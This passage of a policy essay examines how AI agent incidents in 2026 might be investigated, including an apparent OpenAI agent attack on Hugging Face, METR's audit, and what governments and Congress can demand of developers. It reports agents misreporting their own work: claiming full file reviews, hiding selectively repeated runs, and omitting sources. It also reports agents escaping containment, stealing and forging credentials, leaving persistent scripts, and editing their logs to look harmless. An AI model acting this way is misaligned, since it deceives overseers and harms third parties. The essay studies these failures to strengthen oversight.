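Whoever holds the key can decrypt a model, so a quarantine need not be permanent. A developer could also let a few researchers run the model for short periods on machines with no network connection. Some risk would remain, since OpenAI had also intended to isolate the ExploitGym agents, but it would be much smaller than the risk of running tens of thousands of agents at once, and the developer could still test its explanation.

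### Do agents read what they claim to have read?

METR's concerns come from one hurried investigation, but controlled tests have found similar problems. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a job much like an investigator's. Each agent had to review a collection of files, such as the code of a billing service, and report what it found and how much it had covered. The researchers hid one to four defects in each collection. Every collection was short enough for the model to take in at once, so length did not force it to skip files.

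Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. This measure was lenient, because a file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the final report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed hidden defects at about 1.8 times the rate of those that had opened every file.

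Sol opened every file in 41 of its 100 runs. In only three of the other 59 reports did it disclose that it hadn't. If METR's analysts behaved similarly, many of their reports on "all" of a set of documents could have covered only part of it. The sweeps were less vulnerable to this problem because a program gave Sol each section of text in turn, rather than letting Sol choose what to open. The follow-up analysis was more vulnerable because agents decided which transcripts to revisit.

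Sharing the reading among subagents only partly solves the problem. Smyth and colleagues found that agents covered more files when told to delegate, but most of the reports that were still incomplete were misleading. They also cite Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. A subagent's false claim of completeness can therefore pass through several layers of agents to the investigator, who sees only a confident summary.

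### Can agents work out a cause?

To find out why a model behaved as it did, an investigator has to come up with possible causes, design experiments that could rule them out, and recognize when an idea has failed. Two studies from 2026 tested whether agents could do comparable work in AI research.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training method. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips. Epoch compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after Epoch adjusted for the slower training that Sol's method required. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

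The write-ups made the results look better than they were. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from chance variation between them. If ten runs of a useless method differ only by random noise, the best will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level on average. The transcripts show both models recognized that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them in its write-up at all.

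An agent could do the same thing in an incident investigation. Suppose it suspects that a failed login triggers deletions and runs ten batches of replays with slightly different settings. If it reports only the batch with the most deletions, a chance result will make the failed login look like the cause, and staff who read only the report would have no way to tell.

The other study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), had a more encouraging result on honesty and a similar one on quality. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits and further credits for experiments. The unpublished papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

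The agents did all of the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents dropped several attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. The agents' main weakness was judging what the evidence meant. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that none existed, which the reviewer called a huge leap. An agent looking for the source of a bad habit would make the same mistake if it tested three suspicious training tasks, found no effect and reported that training was not the cause.

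AI reviewers noticed many of the problems that human experts later raised. However, they listed fatal flaws alongside minor complaints, and the agents under review added caveats when they should have redesigned the experiments. The reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, but the study included no good AI-written paper for comparison, so the agent may have recognized bad research or may just have rejected everything.

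Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. But other researchers have had similar results with a larger sample. In a December 2026 assessment, they found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*.

### Where AI has found real problems

AI investigators have also had clear successes. Codex compared training answers and found the lead that explained to OpenAI why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. Staff had already narrowed the question to two words and one kind of comparison, and they could check the answer by looking at the scores.

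OpenAI has also used AI to find failures that nobody had thought to look for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes reasoning models that searched ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood got worse, then tried to work out whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one of them, a user had asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, and ChatGPT supplied code that deleted entire rows. The AI judge identified ChatGPT's error as assuming the more destructive meaning of an ambiguous request without asking or providing a backup.

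OpenAI checked its AI judges against labels from human experts. GPT-5 found more of the real problems than the older o3, with fewer false alarms, and o3 did better than o1. The judges also picked up known differences between ChatGPT models without being told what to expect. This is good evidence that AI can find and describe failures at a scale that people can't match.

The method is limited in incidents like the Hugging Face attack, where no user was present to become annoyed. The judges' diagnoses also describe what went wrong in a conversation, but not what in training made the model likely to behave that way.

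AI has become especially good at finding errors in a single document. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how many known errors AI systems could detect in papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models caught about 30%. Eighteen months later, in July 2026, Codex running Sol caught 99% in the part of the test with one error per paper.

The model that caught 99% of the errors in one test opened all the files in only 41% of runs in another, probably because the tasks differ. The first test used papers, each a single document with errors of known types, while an investigator has thousands of documents and often doesn't know what kind of fault to look for. The 99% figure also doesn't count false alarms, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured with an earlier model.

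Some of Sol's weaknesses may already be smaller in newer models, because progress has been fast. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65% on average on tasks from Epoch's own work, such as planning research projects. But Epoch also asked both models to invent a training method, and neither fully matched the human method, even though they probably knew it from their training data. Astra did best by partly rebuilding that method, without mentioning where it came from. An investigator can't rely on an analyst that leaves out the source of its conclusions, even if its work is otherwise better.

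### Why three analyses may be worth little more than one

An obvious response to unreliable analysts is to use several and see whether they agree. If each analysis of the transcripts has a 20% chance of missing a serious deception, and the misses are independent, the chance that three analyses all miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

Now suppose that one model carries out all three, and that half of its misses come from a blind spot that every copy shares. There is a 10% chance that the deception falls in the blind spot, in which case all three analyses miss it. In the other 90% of cases, each analysis has a one in nine chance of missing it, which keeps the overall rate for a single analysis at 20%. The chance that all three miss it is then:

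0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 10.1%

The chance that all three runs miss the deception is almost 13 times what it would be if the analyses were independent. The second and third runs cut the chance of a miss by about 10 percentage points in total, while one extra independent analysis would have cut it by 16. Even a hundred runs would leave a 10% chance of missing the deception.

This changes how reassuring a clean result should be. If an investigator thought at first that there was a 50% chance of serious deception, three independent reports of finding nothing would reduce it to about 0.8%. Three reports from the same model would reduce it only to about 9%. (Both figures assume that the analysts never raise a false alarm.)

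The real size of the shared blind spot is unknown, and the figure of half is only an illustration. METR's experience with the malicious change suggests it isn't negligible, since a second Sol agent was even more lenient than the first. Different prompts can make copies less alike, and METR got somewhat better results by adjusting its prompts. But copies have the same weights, so a prompt can't be expected to remove everything they have in common.

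### Making the analysis easier to trust

Another developer's model is less likely to share habits that came from one company's training, and it would not have taken part in the incident. But the developer may be reluctant to use one because transcripts contain commercially sensitive reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty passages of raw chain of thought. Sending 1,300 full transcripts to a competitor's servers would disclose much more.

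A developer can get around this by running open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. Three of the four that Smyth and colleagues tested covered the files about as well as Sol. Qwen3.8-27B opened every file in 43 of 100 runs and two versions of GLM-5.3 did so in 40 each, compared with 41 for Sol. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 33. The comparison isn't exact, since Sol ran in different software, and opening files doesn't require the judgment that METR found lacking.

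Using another developer's model also won't remove failures that nearly all models share. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with Sol, they saw almost every failure they had seen in Opus 4.8. In Smyth and colleagues' test, every model gave misleading reports in at least 59% of its incomplete runs. A second developer's model is therefore more useful for detecting favoritism toward the first developer's agents than for catching incomplete reading.

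Different models can also repeat an error that comes from the records. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) audited two public rankings of AI agents and found stored transcripts in which actions written by the grader appeared as the agent's own. Analyst models from three companies could all blame the agent for such an action. One ranking had also stored about half of an agent's conversations as failures, with no error message, because the grader had never scored them. Liu recommends marking every recorded action with the component that produced it and reporting what share of the runs the grader scored. A developer could do both before any analyst starts work.

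Staff can measure how much the analysts miss by planting test cases. Before an analysis, they could add 20 altered transcripts in which an agent hides something from a person. If the analysts find 18, their estimated detection rate is 90%. If they also find 45 real cases, the best estimate is 50 real cases in total. But with only 20 planted cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 68%, which would mean about 66 real cases. Staff should also plant innocent transcripts that look suspicious, to measure false alarms.

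METR used a version of this method to date the agents' actions. Individual actions had no timestamps, so an analysis agent estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to see the time. To test the estimates, the investigators hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and compared it with the estimate. The median error was 12 seconds, and the largest was about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied the correct times for 20 actions as a separate check. METR had no correct answers against which to check its account of the agents' motives, so it could trust that account much less than its timeline.

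Planted cases are informative only if they resemble real ones. Staff can imitate an agent that lies obviously, but not a form of deception that nobody has thought of. A capable analyst might also recognize a planted case and handle it with unusual care, so a high score is better evidence of competence than of honesty.

People can check an AI analyst's work directly. NIST, the US government's standards agency, used an AI tool to look for agents that had cheated on tests, and people confirmed every case of successful cheating that it reported. This catches false alarms but, as NIST acknowledges, not missed cases. To find those, people also have to read passages that the tool did not flag.

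Staff would need an estimated 10,000 hours to check 100 complete transcripts of two million tokens each. They could instead read 300 random passages of 20,000 tokens, at an hour each. If they found no deception, they could be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than 1% of passages, but that could still be almost 1,300 of the 130,000 passages in the full set. Random checks can therefore show whether an analyst has badly misjudged something common, but they are poor at ruling out a rare, serious act. To find such an act, staff do better to read the passages around important moments, such as the first use of stolen credentials.

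Human readers make mistakes too. METR found short passages hard to understand without the surrounding context. Experts also disagree with each other. According to Kirgis and colleagues, two committees that judged the same papers for the AI conference NeurIPS reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. Two people should therefore label some of the same passages separately, so the developer knows how often its staff agree before it counts the model's disagreements with them as errors.

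Ordinary software can do some of the checking. A program can confirm that every quotation in an analyst's report appears in the transcript, and that the analyst opened every file it claims to have read. These checks require almost no resources and would have exposed many of the false claims in Smyth and colleagues' study, but they can't establish whether a summary is fair.

Reproducing the behavior is the best test of a proposed cause because it doesn't depend on the analyst's honesty. If an AI analyst blames a failed login for the dental clinic agent's deletions, staff can rerun the task with and without the failed login and check the database to see whether the data is gone. Staff should decide on the number of runs and the measure of success in advance, which would prevent the kind of selective repetition that Epoch found. They should also not let the analyst grade the results.

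The Hugging Face attack would be much harder to reproduce, even if OpenAI reopened its main model to researchers. Investigators could show a saved copy of the message board to one agent at a time and see what makes an agent join. But about 1,200 agents created that board over several days, each responding to what the others had written. To find out why the group planned the attack, investigators might have to run a large group again, inside a convincing imitation of the systems the original group attacked.

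## What does a government depend on when the developer depends on its models?

Ministers routinely take the word of epidemiologists and bridge engineers whose work they can't check. Philosophers have a good account of why this can be reasonable, but it assumes that the expert has worked out the answer. If a developer's staff got their answer from a model, that assumption may be false.

### When it is rational to take an expert's word

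In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that people can have good reason to believe something without having evidence for it themselves. Suppose an engineer has good reasons to believe that a bridge will hold. An official who hasn't seen the calculations and couldn't follow them also has good reason to believe it, provided the official has good reasons to believe that the engineer does. Deferring is sometimes more rational than thinking for oneself, because officials who insisted on working everything out themselves would end up with worse beliefs.

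Experts also defer to other experts. Hardwig's example was a 99-author physics paper about short-lived particles. Some of its authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

Hardwig added that a chain of trust has to end with somebody who has the evidence. An official may trust an executive who trusts an engineer, but if everyone in the chain is relying on someone else, repeating the claim gives no more reason to believe it.

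Laypeople can't judge an expert's reasoning, but they can ask whether the expert is competent and honest, has the evidence, and has no stake in the answer. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig also required experts to know the limits of their own knowledge. Bridge engineers usually meet these conditions. They hold licenses they can lose, and another engineer can repeat their calculations.

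### Adding a model to the chain

Suppose the agent that deleted the dental clinics' records also deletes records at several hospitals. The health minister asks the developer's chief executive whether it will happen again. The executive asks an engineer, who has a model read the transcripts and write up the cause.

The minister can judge the engineer's competence by their training and past work. A model also has a track record, but a good result on one kind of task is weak evidence of how it will do on another, as the uneven test results of AI analysts show. Developers also replace their models every few months, so the record may belong to an older version. An engineer can vouch for the model if they have tested it on cases with known answers, but not if they have only found its reports convincing.

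Honesty is harder to secure. US law makes it a crime to knowingly give the federal government false information on an important matter, so executives have a strong reason to be careful. A model faces no such penalty, and an executive who sincerely repeats its false summary has not lied. The government could therefore receive false information even if every person involved was honest, and there would be nobody to punish for it.

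Whether the model has the evidence depends on what the minister wants to know. The transcripts largely show what the agent did, so a model that has read them has that evidence, and an engineer can check parts of its account. Why training produced an agent that behaves this way is a separate question that the transcripts don't settle. If the engineer accepts the model's theory about that without testing it, nobody in the chain has the evidence, and Hardwig's argument gives the minister no reason to believe the answer. The engineer can get the evidence by testing the theory with replays or retraining.

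Hardwig took seriously the idea that a community can know something that none of its members knows alone. A developer could know the answer in this way if its staff each understand a part of it. This is much less convincing if part of the answer was only ever in a model's output, because the minister then has nobody to call to defend that part.

### What an executive can truthfully say

An executive in this position can still tell the minister when the company revoked the agent's access, which customers it warned, which records it kept, and how many tests it ran. The executive can also say who or what did the analysis and how much of it people checked.

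The executive can't truthfully say that the problem is fixed. It would be more useful to tell the minister, "We changed the training and reran the task 3,000 times under the conditions that led to the deletions. We saw none. We do not know why the model did this, and a model wrote most of our analysis." Zero deletions in 3,000 reruns is compatible with a true rate of about 0.1%, so if hospitals create those conditions 10,000 times a week, there could still be about ten deletions a week.

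A model's explanation of an incident tends to lose its qualifications as people pass it on. The model might report that a failed login came before most of the deletions and is a plausible cause. The engineer writes that the failed login was probably the cause. The executive says that the company has identified the cause, and the minister tells parliament that the company has found the fault. Each person simplifies a little, so the claim becomes more certain without any new evidence.

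Treating repeated claims as independent evidence can make a minister too confident. Suppose the minister initially sees a 50% chance that the failed login was the cause, and the model's report justifies raising that to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the engineer and the executive then only repeat the report, the probability should stay at 80%. If the minister instead treats all three accounts as independent, the odds become 4³, or 64 to 1, which is a probability of over 98%.

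Now suppose the engineer runs a test that would confirm a true cause 90% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. If the test confirms the cause, the odds that it is the true one rise to 18 to 1, or about 95%. An official should therefore ask each person in the chain how they checked the claim, not how confident they are.

Officials briefed in July 2026 would have heard OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's first account of the break-ins by its own models. Both companies apparently believed what they said, but neither account lasted beyond September.

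### The comparison with Deepwater Horizon

The US government has depended on a company in a crisis before. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and BP's well then leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The government didn't have the equipment or staff to seal a well about 5,000 feet underwater. When reporters asked Thad Allen, the Coast Guard admiral leading the response, about pushing BP aside, he asked what the government would replace it with.

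BP was not a trustworthy expert on every point. Early official estimates put the leak at 1,000 and then 5,000 barrels a day. Government scientists eventually concluded that it had started at about 62,000. In 2012 BP pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over its statements about the flow.

But the government could find people to check BP's work. Energy Secretary Steven Chu brought in scientists from the national laboratories. According to the presidential commission's report, *Deep Water* (2011), they supervised BP's plans more closely after an attempt to plug the well with heavy mud failed in May.

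In July BP closed a new cap on the well, and the pressure inside rose less than engineers had expected. Oil may have been escaping through the surrounding rock, and if so, keeping the cap closed could have caused a disaster. Paul Hsieh, a government hydrologist in California, used the readings to build a model of the reservoir overnight. It showed that an undamaged well could produce the same pressure because so much oil had already escaped. The government let the cap stay closed.

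Hsieh had never worked on this well but could test the company's account from the raw readings alone, because scientists understood how fluids move through rock. An equally gifted outsider with every transcript from the Hugging Face attack could not calculate whether OpenAI's next model would do the same thing, because nobody inside or outside the company has a theory for predicting that.

AI investigators have one advantage, because a developer can copy a model and rerun it as often as it likes, while nobody could copy the well and close the cap 500 times to see what happened. An outsider who can't calculate the answer may therefore still be able to find it by experiment.

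### What a government should ask for

A government can learn what a company knows by hiring its engineers, questioning its executives under oath and seizing its documents. These methods transfer knowledge that somebody already has, so they yield less when the knowledge doesn't exist.

Powers to question staff and seize documents would still have revealed a lot after the Hugging Face attack. One team at OpenAI had seen the agents' message board in late May, and an official could have asked what that team did next. Former employees would also know where the company keeps its records and which ones are likely to be incomplete. But if AI agents did all the work and an employee approved a one-page summary, the employee can only tell the official what the summary says. The agents' documentation would be longer, but it wouldn't necessarily give the real reasons for what they did.

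Officials need to be able to run experiments to learn something the company doesn't know. For that they need access to the model that misbehaved, including saved copies from earlier in its training, and to the raw transcripts and reward scores. They also need computing power. If one replay costs $100, testing ten possible causes with 500 replays each, plus 500 more for comparison, would cost $550,000, which any national government could afford. Retraining a frontier model to test a theory about its training would cost far more, and only the developer may have suitable machines. A government would then need the power to require the developer to run the test while outsiders watched.

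Evidence can also disappear, so a government should first order the developer to preserve it. The order should cover documents, the model's weights and the key to any encrypted model. Officials could run the model on the developer's premises instead of taking the weights away, which would create another copy that somebody could steal.

Even complete records may become less useful. At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, was asked how far away AI systems were from communicating in ways people could no longer clearly interpret. He answered "Minus 12 months" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English. Hobbhahn said other models could be trained to translate, but called this a very brittle solution. An official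 with a legal right to all the transcripts would then depend on a translating model to read them.

### What outsiders obtained in 2026

On July 28, 2026, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate incidents like the Hugging Face attack. According to The Decoder, METR called for investigators to determine whether particular reinforcement learning runs had strengthened the misbehavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

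The next day, METR and Redwood Research agreed to a much narrower investigation with OpenAI. METR lists seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the ExploitGym test contributed. OpenAI requested the last question. It was reasonable, since the test's impossible tasks clearly did contribute, but it pointed toward an explanation specific to one test.

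The investigators agreed to leave out whether the attack was part of a broader pattern and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They also left out how training had produced the behavior, how well the safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI had investigated competently. These omissions include most of what a government would need to judge the risk of a repeat.

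OpenAI also set the dates. The official period ran from June 26 to July 13, but nearly everything the investigators reviewed dated from July 7 or later. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could request data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the work. As a safeguard, METR negotiated a statement at the front of the report on whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledgment. According to that statement, it had not. One acknowledged redaction covers how OpenAI trained and used the main model, which someone looking for the cause in training would want to know.

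Senator Richard Blumenthal objected to these terms in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Citing the New York Times, Blumenthal (2026) wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data from only one week. He asked whether OpenAI had refused the investigators anything they requested.

METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. METR still stands by its conclusions, and it praises OpenAI for sharing more than the company had first agreed to. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data.

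METR's investigation was worth doing even on these terms, because without it the public would probably still believe that the agents had mainly wanted test solutions. But an investigator who needs to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, and readers can't tell what METR would otherwise have written differently. METR and Redwood Research refused payment from OpenAI, which removes the financial pressure, but they would still need its permission to investigate again unless they had a legal right of access.

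Outsiders also gained access to other parts of developers' work in 2026. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes three-week tests of the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, and the testers found new weaknesses at both companies. METR had also raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so money is not its main constraint. But companies legitimately worry about confidentiality. METR itself disclosed two security incidents in August, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

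A government can avoid some of this dependence by running models itself. During the British AI Security Institute's security tests, an agent took unsanctioned actions and, when challenged in public, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) reports that the institute ended all the runs within an hour of an alert on July 28 and began planning an independent review with METR. Because the institute had run the tests, it didn't need a company's permission to examine what the agent had done. It would still need the developer's help to find out what in the agent's training had caused this behavior.

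### What Congress has tried to find out

Members of Congress mostly began by sending letters. In a letter dated September 9, Blumenthal asked OpenAI for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and for every website they had used to coordinate. He also asked how design changes in GPT-6 Astra would affect records of the model's reasoning, which is an especially useful question because it concerns the evidence future investigators will have.

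Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry the same week. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Hawley called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that its report had "redacted many important details". *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that the inquiry letter contained 16 questions, with answers due by October 1.

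A company doesn't have to answer a letter from a member of Congress. Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for the agents' logs, and the company replied on August 31 by pointing to its public reports and presentations. In a second letter, Casar called the reply insufficient because it did not include the logs. LaCasse also reports that House Democrats were preparing to create a select committee on AI with subpoena power if they won the chamber in November.

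Subpoenas would solve only part of the problem, because Congress would still have to analyze what it received. If Casar had received all 1,300 transcripts that METR studied, reading them might have taken one person 65 working years. A House member can employ 18 permanent staff, who at that rate would need more than three and a half years if they did nothing else. Congress would have to hire outside experts or use AI analysts.

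Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on September 30. According to Hawley, Altman declined an invitation to testify, so senators heard about OpenAI's agents from people outside the company, including METR's president, Chris Painter. In his written testimony, Painter stressed that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what people have observed from AI systems (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Painter also called for developers to disclose more about their models' capabilities and about incidents.

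Even this short chain may have changed a fact. METR's report says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but according to Liu, Painter told the senators that the number was about 10,000. The two figures may count different things, or someone may have made a mistake. The discrepancy matters little, and anyone can check the figure against a published report. Senators could not do the same if the disputed fact came from a model's unpublished analysis of its own developer's training data.

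Another witness, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, described how the chain could grow longer if companies automate AI research. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, predicts that people will then be like the board of directors of a company made up entirely of AIs, and will rely on AI-generated explanations to understand what is happening. A real board, however, can at least question its managers and replace them with people who understand the business. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such automation by the end of 2028 at about 50%. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that developers had not reached this point by October 2026.

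The law professor Paul Ohm said courts face a related problem because criminal laws usually require proof of intent, a requirement that is hard to apply to an autonomous system. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability for cases where agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a party pays for harm whether or not it was at fault. Hawley also supported the general idea that whoever breaks something should pay for it.

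Strict liability suits unexplained incidents because a victim only has to show that the agent caused the harm. The PocketOS transcript would be enough to show this, even if nobody ever learned why the agent deleted the database. However, compensating the victim does not establish whether the next model is safe.

### A federal body for investigating incidents

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI noted in a September article, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined it had done so with OpenAI's consent.

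One proposal is for Congress to create a body like the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and can issue subpoenas. The new body could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved, and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would open an investigation only after a clear trigger, investigate only that incident, and guard some confidential information. One agency would take the lead so that companies don't face several investigations at once.

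This would fix the main weaknesses of the 2026 arrangement. Investigators would not need the company's agreement to ask how training had produced the behavior, and they could publish without worrying about whether they would be invited back. A duty to preserve evidence could also cover models, as aircraft operators have to preserve wreckage.

The NTSB also depends on company experts. It usually invites the manufacturer and the airline to take part in an investigation because their engineers know the aircraft, and it manages the conflict of interest by keeping control of the analysis and conclusions. An AI board could copy the NTSB's legal powers at once, but it could not count on the developer's engineers to understand its models as well as aircraft engineers understand their planes. It would need more scientists and computing power of its own than the NTSB does, and it would have to do original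 research on some cases.

The board would also have to say openly when it had not found a cause. If Congress expected an answer every time, investigators would be under pressure to accept the most plausible explanation, and a model could easily produce one.

### Three proposals in Congress

As of December 4, 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and had passed none of them. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

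Any of the three would give the government its own staff to test models, and so some evidence about them that doesn't come from the developer. The government would then depend less on the developer's word. Such capacity has support elsewhere in Congress. At a hearing the week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, Senator Maria Cantwell raised the need for a strong federal testing program, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

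Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could learn a good deal under the Act, but would have to decide case by case what counts as dangerous.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model. That puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is useful when nobody can explain a model, because the developer can't win approval just because the government has no proof of danger. But approval before release comes too late for incidents inside the company. The main model in the Hugging Face attack, for example, was never meant for release.

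The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would do the most about unexplained incidents. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Evaluators inside OpenAI in late May might have heard about the message board while the company was still training the main model. They could also see which records the company keeps before an incident occurs. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which could give investigators time to catch up.

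Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Given how quickly Claude took over parts of Anthropic's research in 2026, evaluators who arrive in 2028 may find fewer people who can answer their questions. The evaluators may also come to depend on the company if they learn the systems from its staff and use its models for their analysis, so the government would need to rotate them and give them tools from other sources.

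States are taking similar steps. LaCasse reports that California has passed laws providing for independent organizations to assess new frontier models by 2028 and for a public register of AI auditors by 2029. These organizations and auditors could supply some of the experts a federal regulator would need.

### Does shared ignorance help the government?

A government might seem to be in a stronger position when the developer can't explain its model. Officials normally defer to a company because it knows more than they do. A developer that has no tested explanation for an incident loses that advantage, and its confidence that the model is safe deserves no more weight than a minister's doubts. The government can then do its job of deciding, on the public's behalf, how much risk is acceptable.

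The US Food and Drug Administration already approves drugs without requiring companies to know how they work, as long as trials show that they are safe and effective. A government could likewise refuse to accept explanations it can't check and ask for test results instead. The comparison is imperfect because a drug stays the same after its trial, while developers keep changing their models. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. But the example shows that officials can set conditions for a product's use without understanding how it works.

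The argument is right about who should decide, but it overstates what the government can do. A developer that can't explain why its agent deletes databases still knows which customers run the agent, how to revoke its access, and what else would stop working as a result. Thad Allen's question about BP applies here. The government had full authority over the oil spill but still needed BP's equipment and staff to end it.

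Not knowing the cause of an incident can also protect a developer. Its executives can't lie about something nobody has investigated, and an investigation may find evidence that the developer was at fault. If officials accept "we don't know" as a complete answer, developers have less reason to pay for investigations and more reason to let models do work that people would otherwise have to understand. A government could change this by putting developers at a disadvantage when they can't explain an incident, for instance by requiring stricter limits on a model until the developer has a tested explanation. Developers would then have a financial reason to keep records and retain people who can interpret them.

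## What can be done in a crisis before anyone has an explanation?

Hugging Face shut the attacking agents out of its systems on July 13, 2026, a week before it learned whose they were. It could replace stolen credentials without knowing who the agents belonged to or why they had attacked.

A developer can do a lot immediately after an unexplained incident, but some measures depend on knowing why the model acted as it did. Developers can go wrong by waiting for an explanation before they stop a model, or by assuming that stopping it has fixed the underlying problem.

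### Measures that need no explanation

Stopping a run is usually the fastest measure, and if no customer depends on the run, only the unfinished work is lost. Its main weakness is that responders may be slow to do it. On July 19 a security tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a cloud storage service, took control of an underlying machine and gave themselves a new administrator account.

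Programs that agents install can also remain after the run ends. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents installed a script on its servers that checked for new commands every five seconds, and stopping the agents would not have removed it. The agents had also replaced a trusted software image in OpenAI's package store with their own version. OpenAI found no sign that anything else had run it, but another job could have done so later.

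Revoking credentials causes little disruption unless many programs share a login, as they did at OpenAI, because then they all lose access together. An agent can get around the revocation by making new credentials. OpenAI's agents stole the key that the package store used to sign administrator passes, so they could forge a new pass whenever they needed one. Responders then have to replace the signing key as well as the passes, and find any accounts the agents created. OpenAI removed 22 such accounts on July 20.

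Isolating the weights stops anyone from running the model, including researchers who want to replay the incident. It fails if somebody overlooks a copy. By July 23 OpenAI's staff had reported that everything using the main model's family was shut down, and two days later the company stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On July 29 it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family. A developer that keeps a list of every copy and where it runs could avoid this delay.

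A developer or customer can keep a service running by returning to an earlier model, as OpenAI did in 2025 after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. This won't help if the earlier model has the same fault. For example, a customer who switched from GPT-5.5 back to GPT-5.4 would still have seen the goblins.

Some services may also rely on abilities the earlier model lacks. Suppose a hospital's agent handles 1,000 referrals a day and the earlier model fails on a fifth of them. Staff would have to process 200 referrals a day by hand, and the hospital may no longer employ enough people to do that. It could check in advance whether it has enough staff by running on the earlier model for one day every few months.

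The developer may depend on the withdrawn model as well. METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. If OpenAI had withdrawn Sol completely, the investigators would have needed another way to analyze the transcripts before they could start.

### Measures that do need one

A developer can retrain a model without knowing what caused its behavior, but it has to guess what to change. OpenAI is adding graders that reward models for recognizing a broken task and stopping safely, and training tasks that teach them to distrust unauthorized instructions. These are sensible responses to patterns OpenAI found in the transcripts, but they take time and computing power. They will fail if the behavior had a different cause or if the model learns to behave well only in similar tests.

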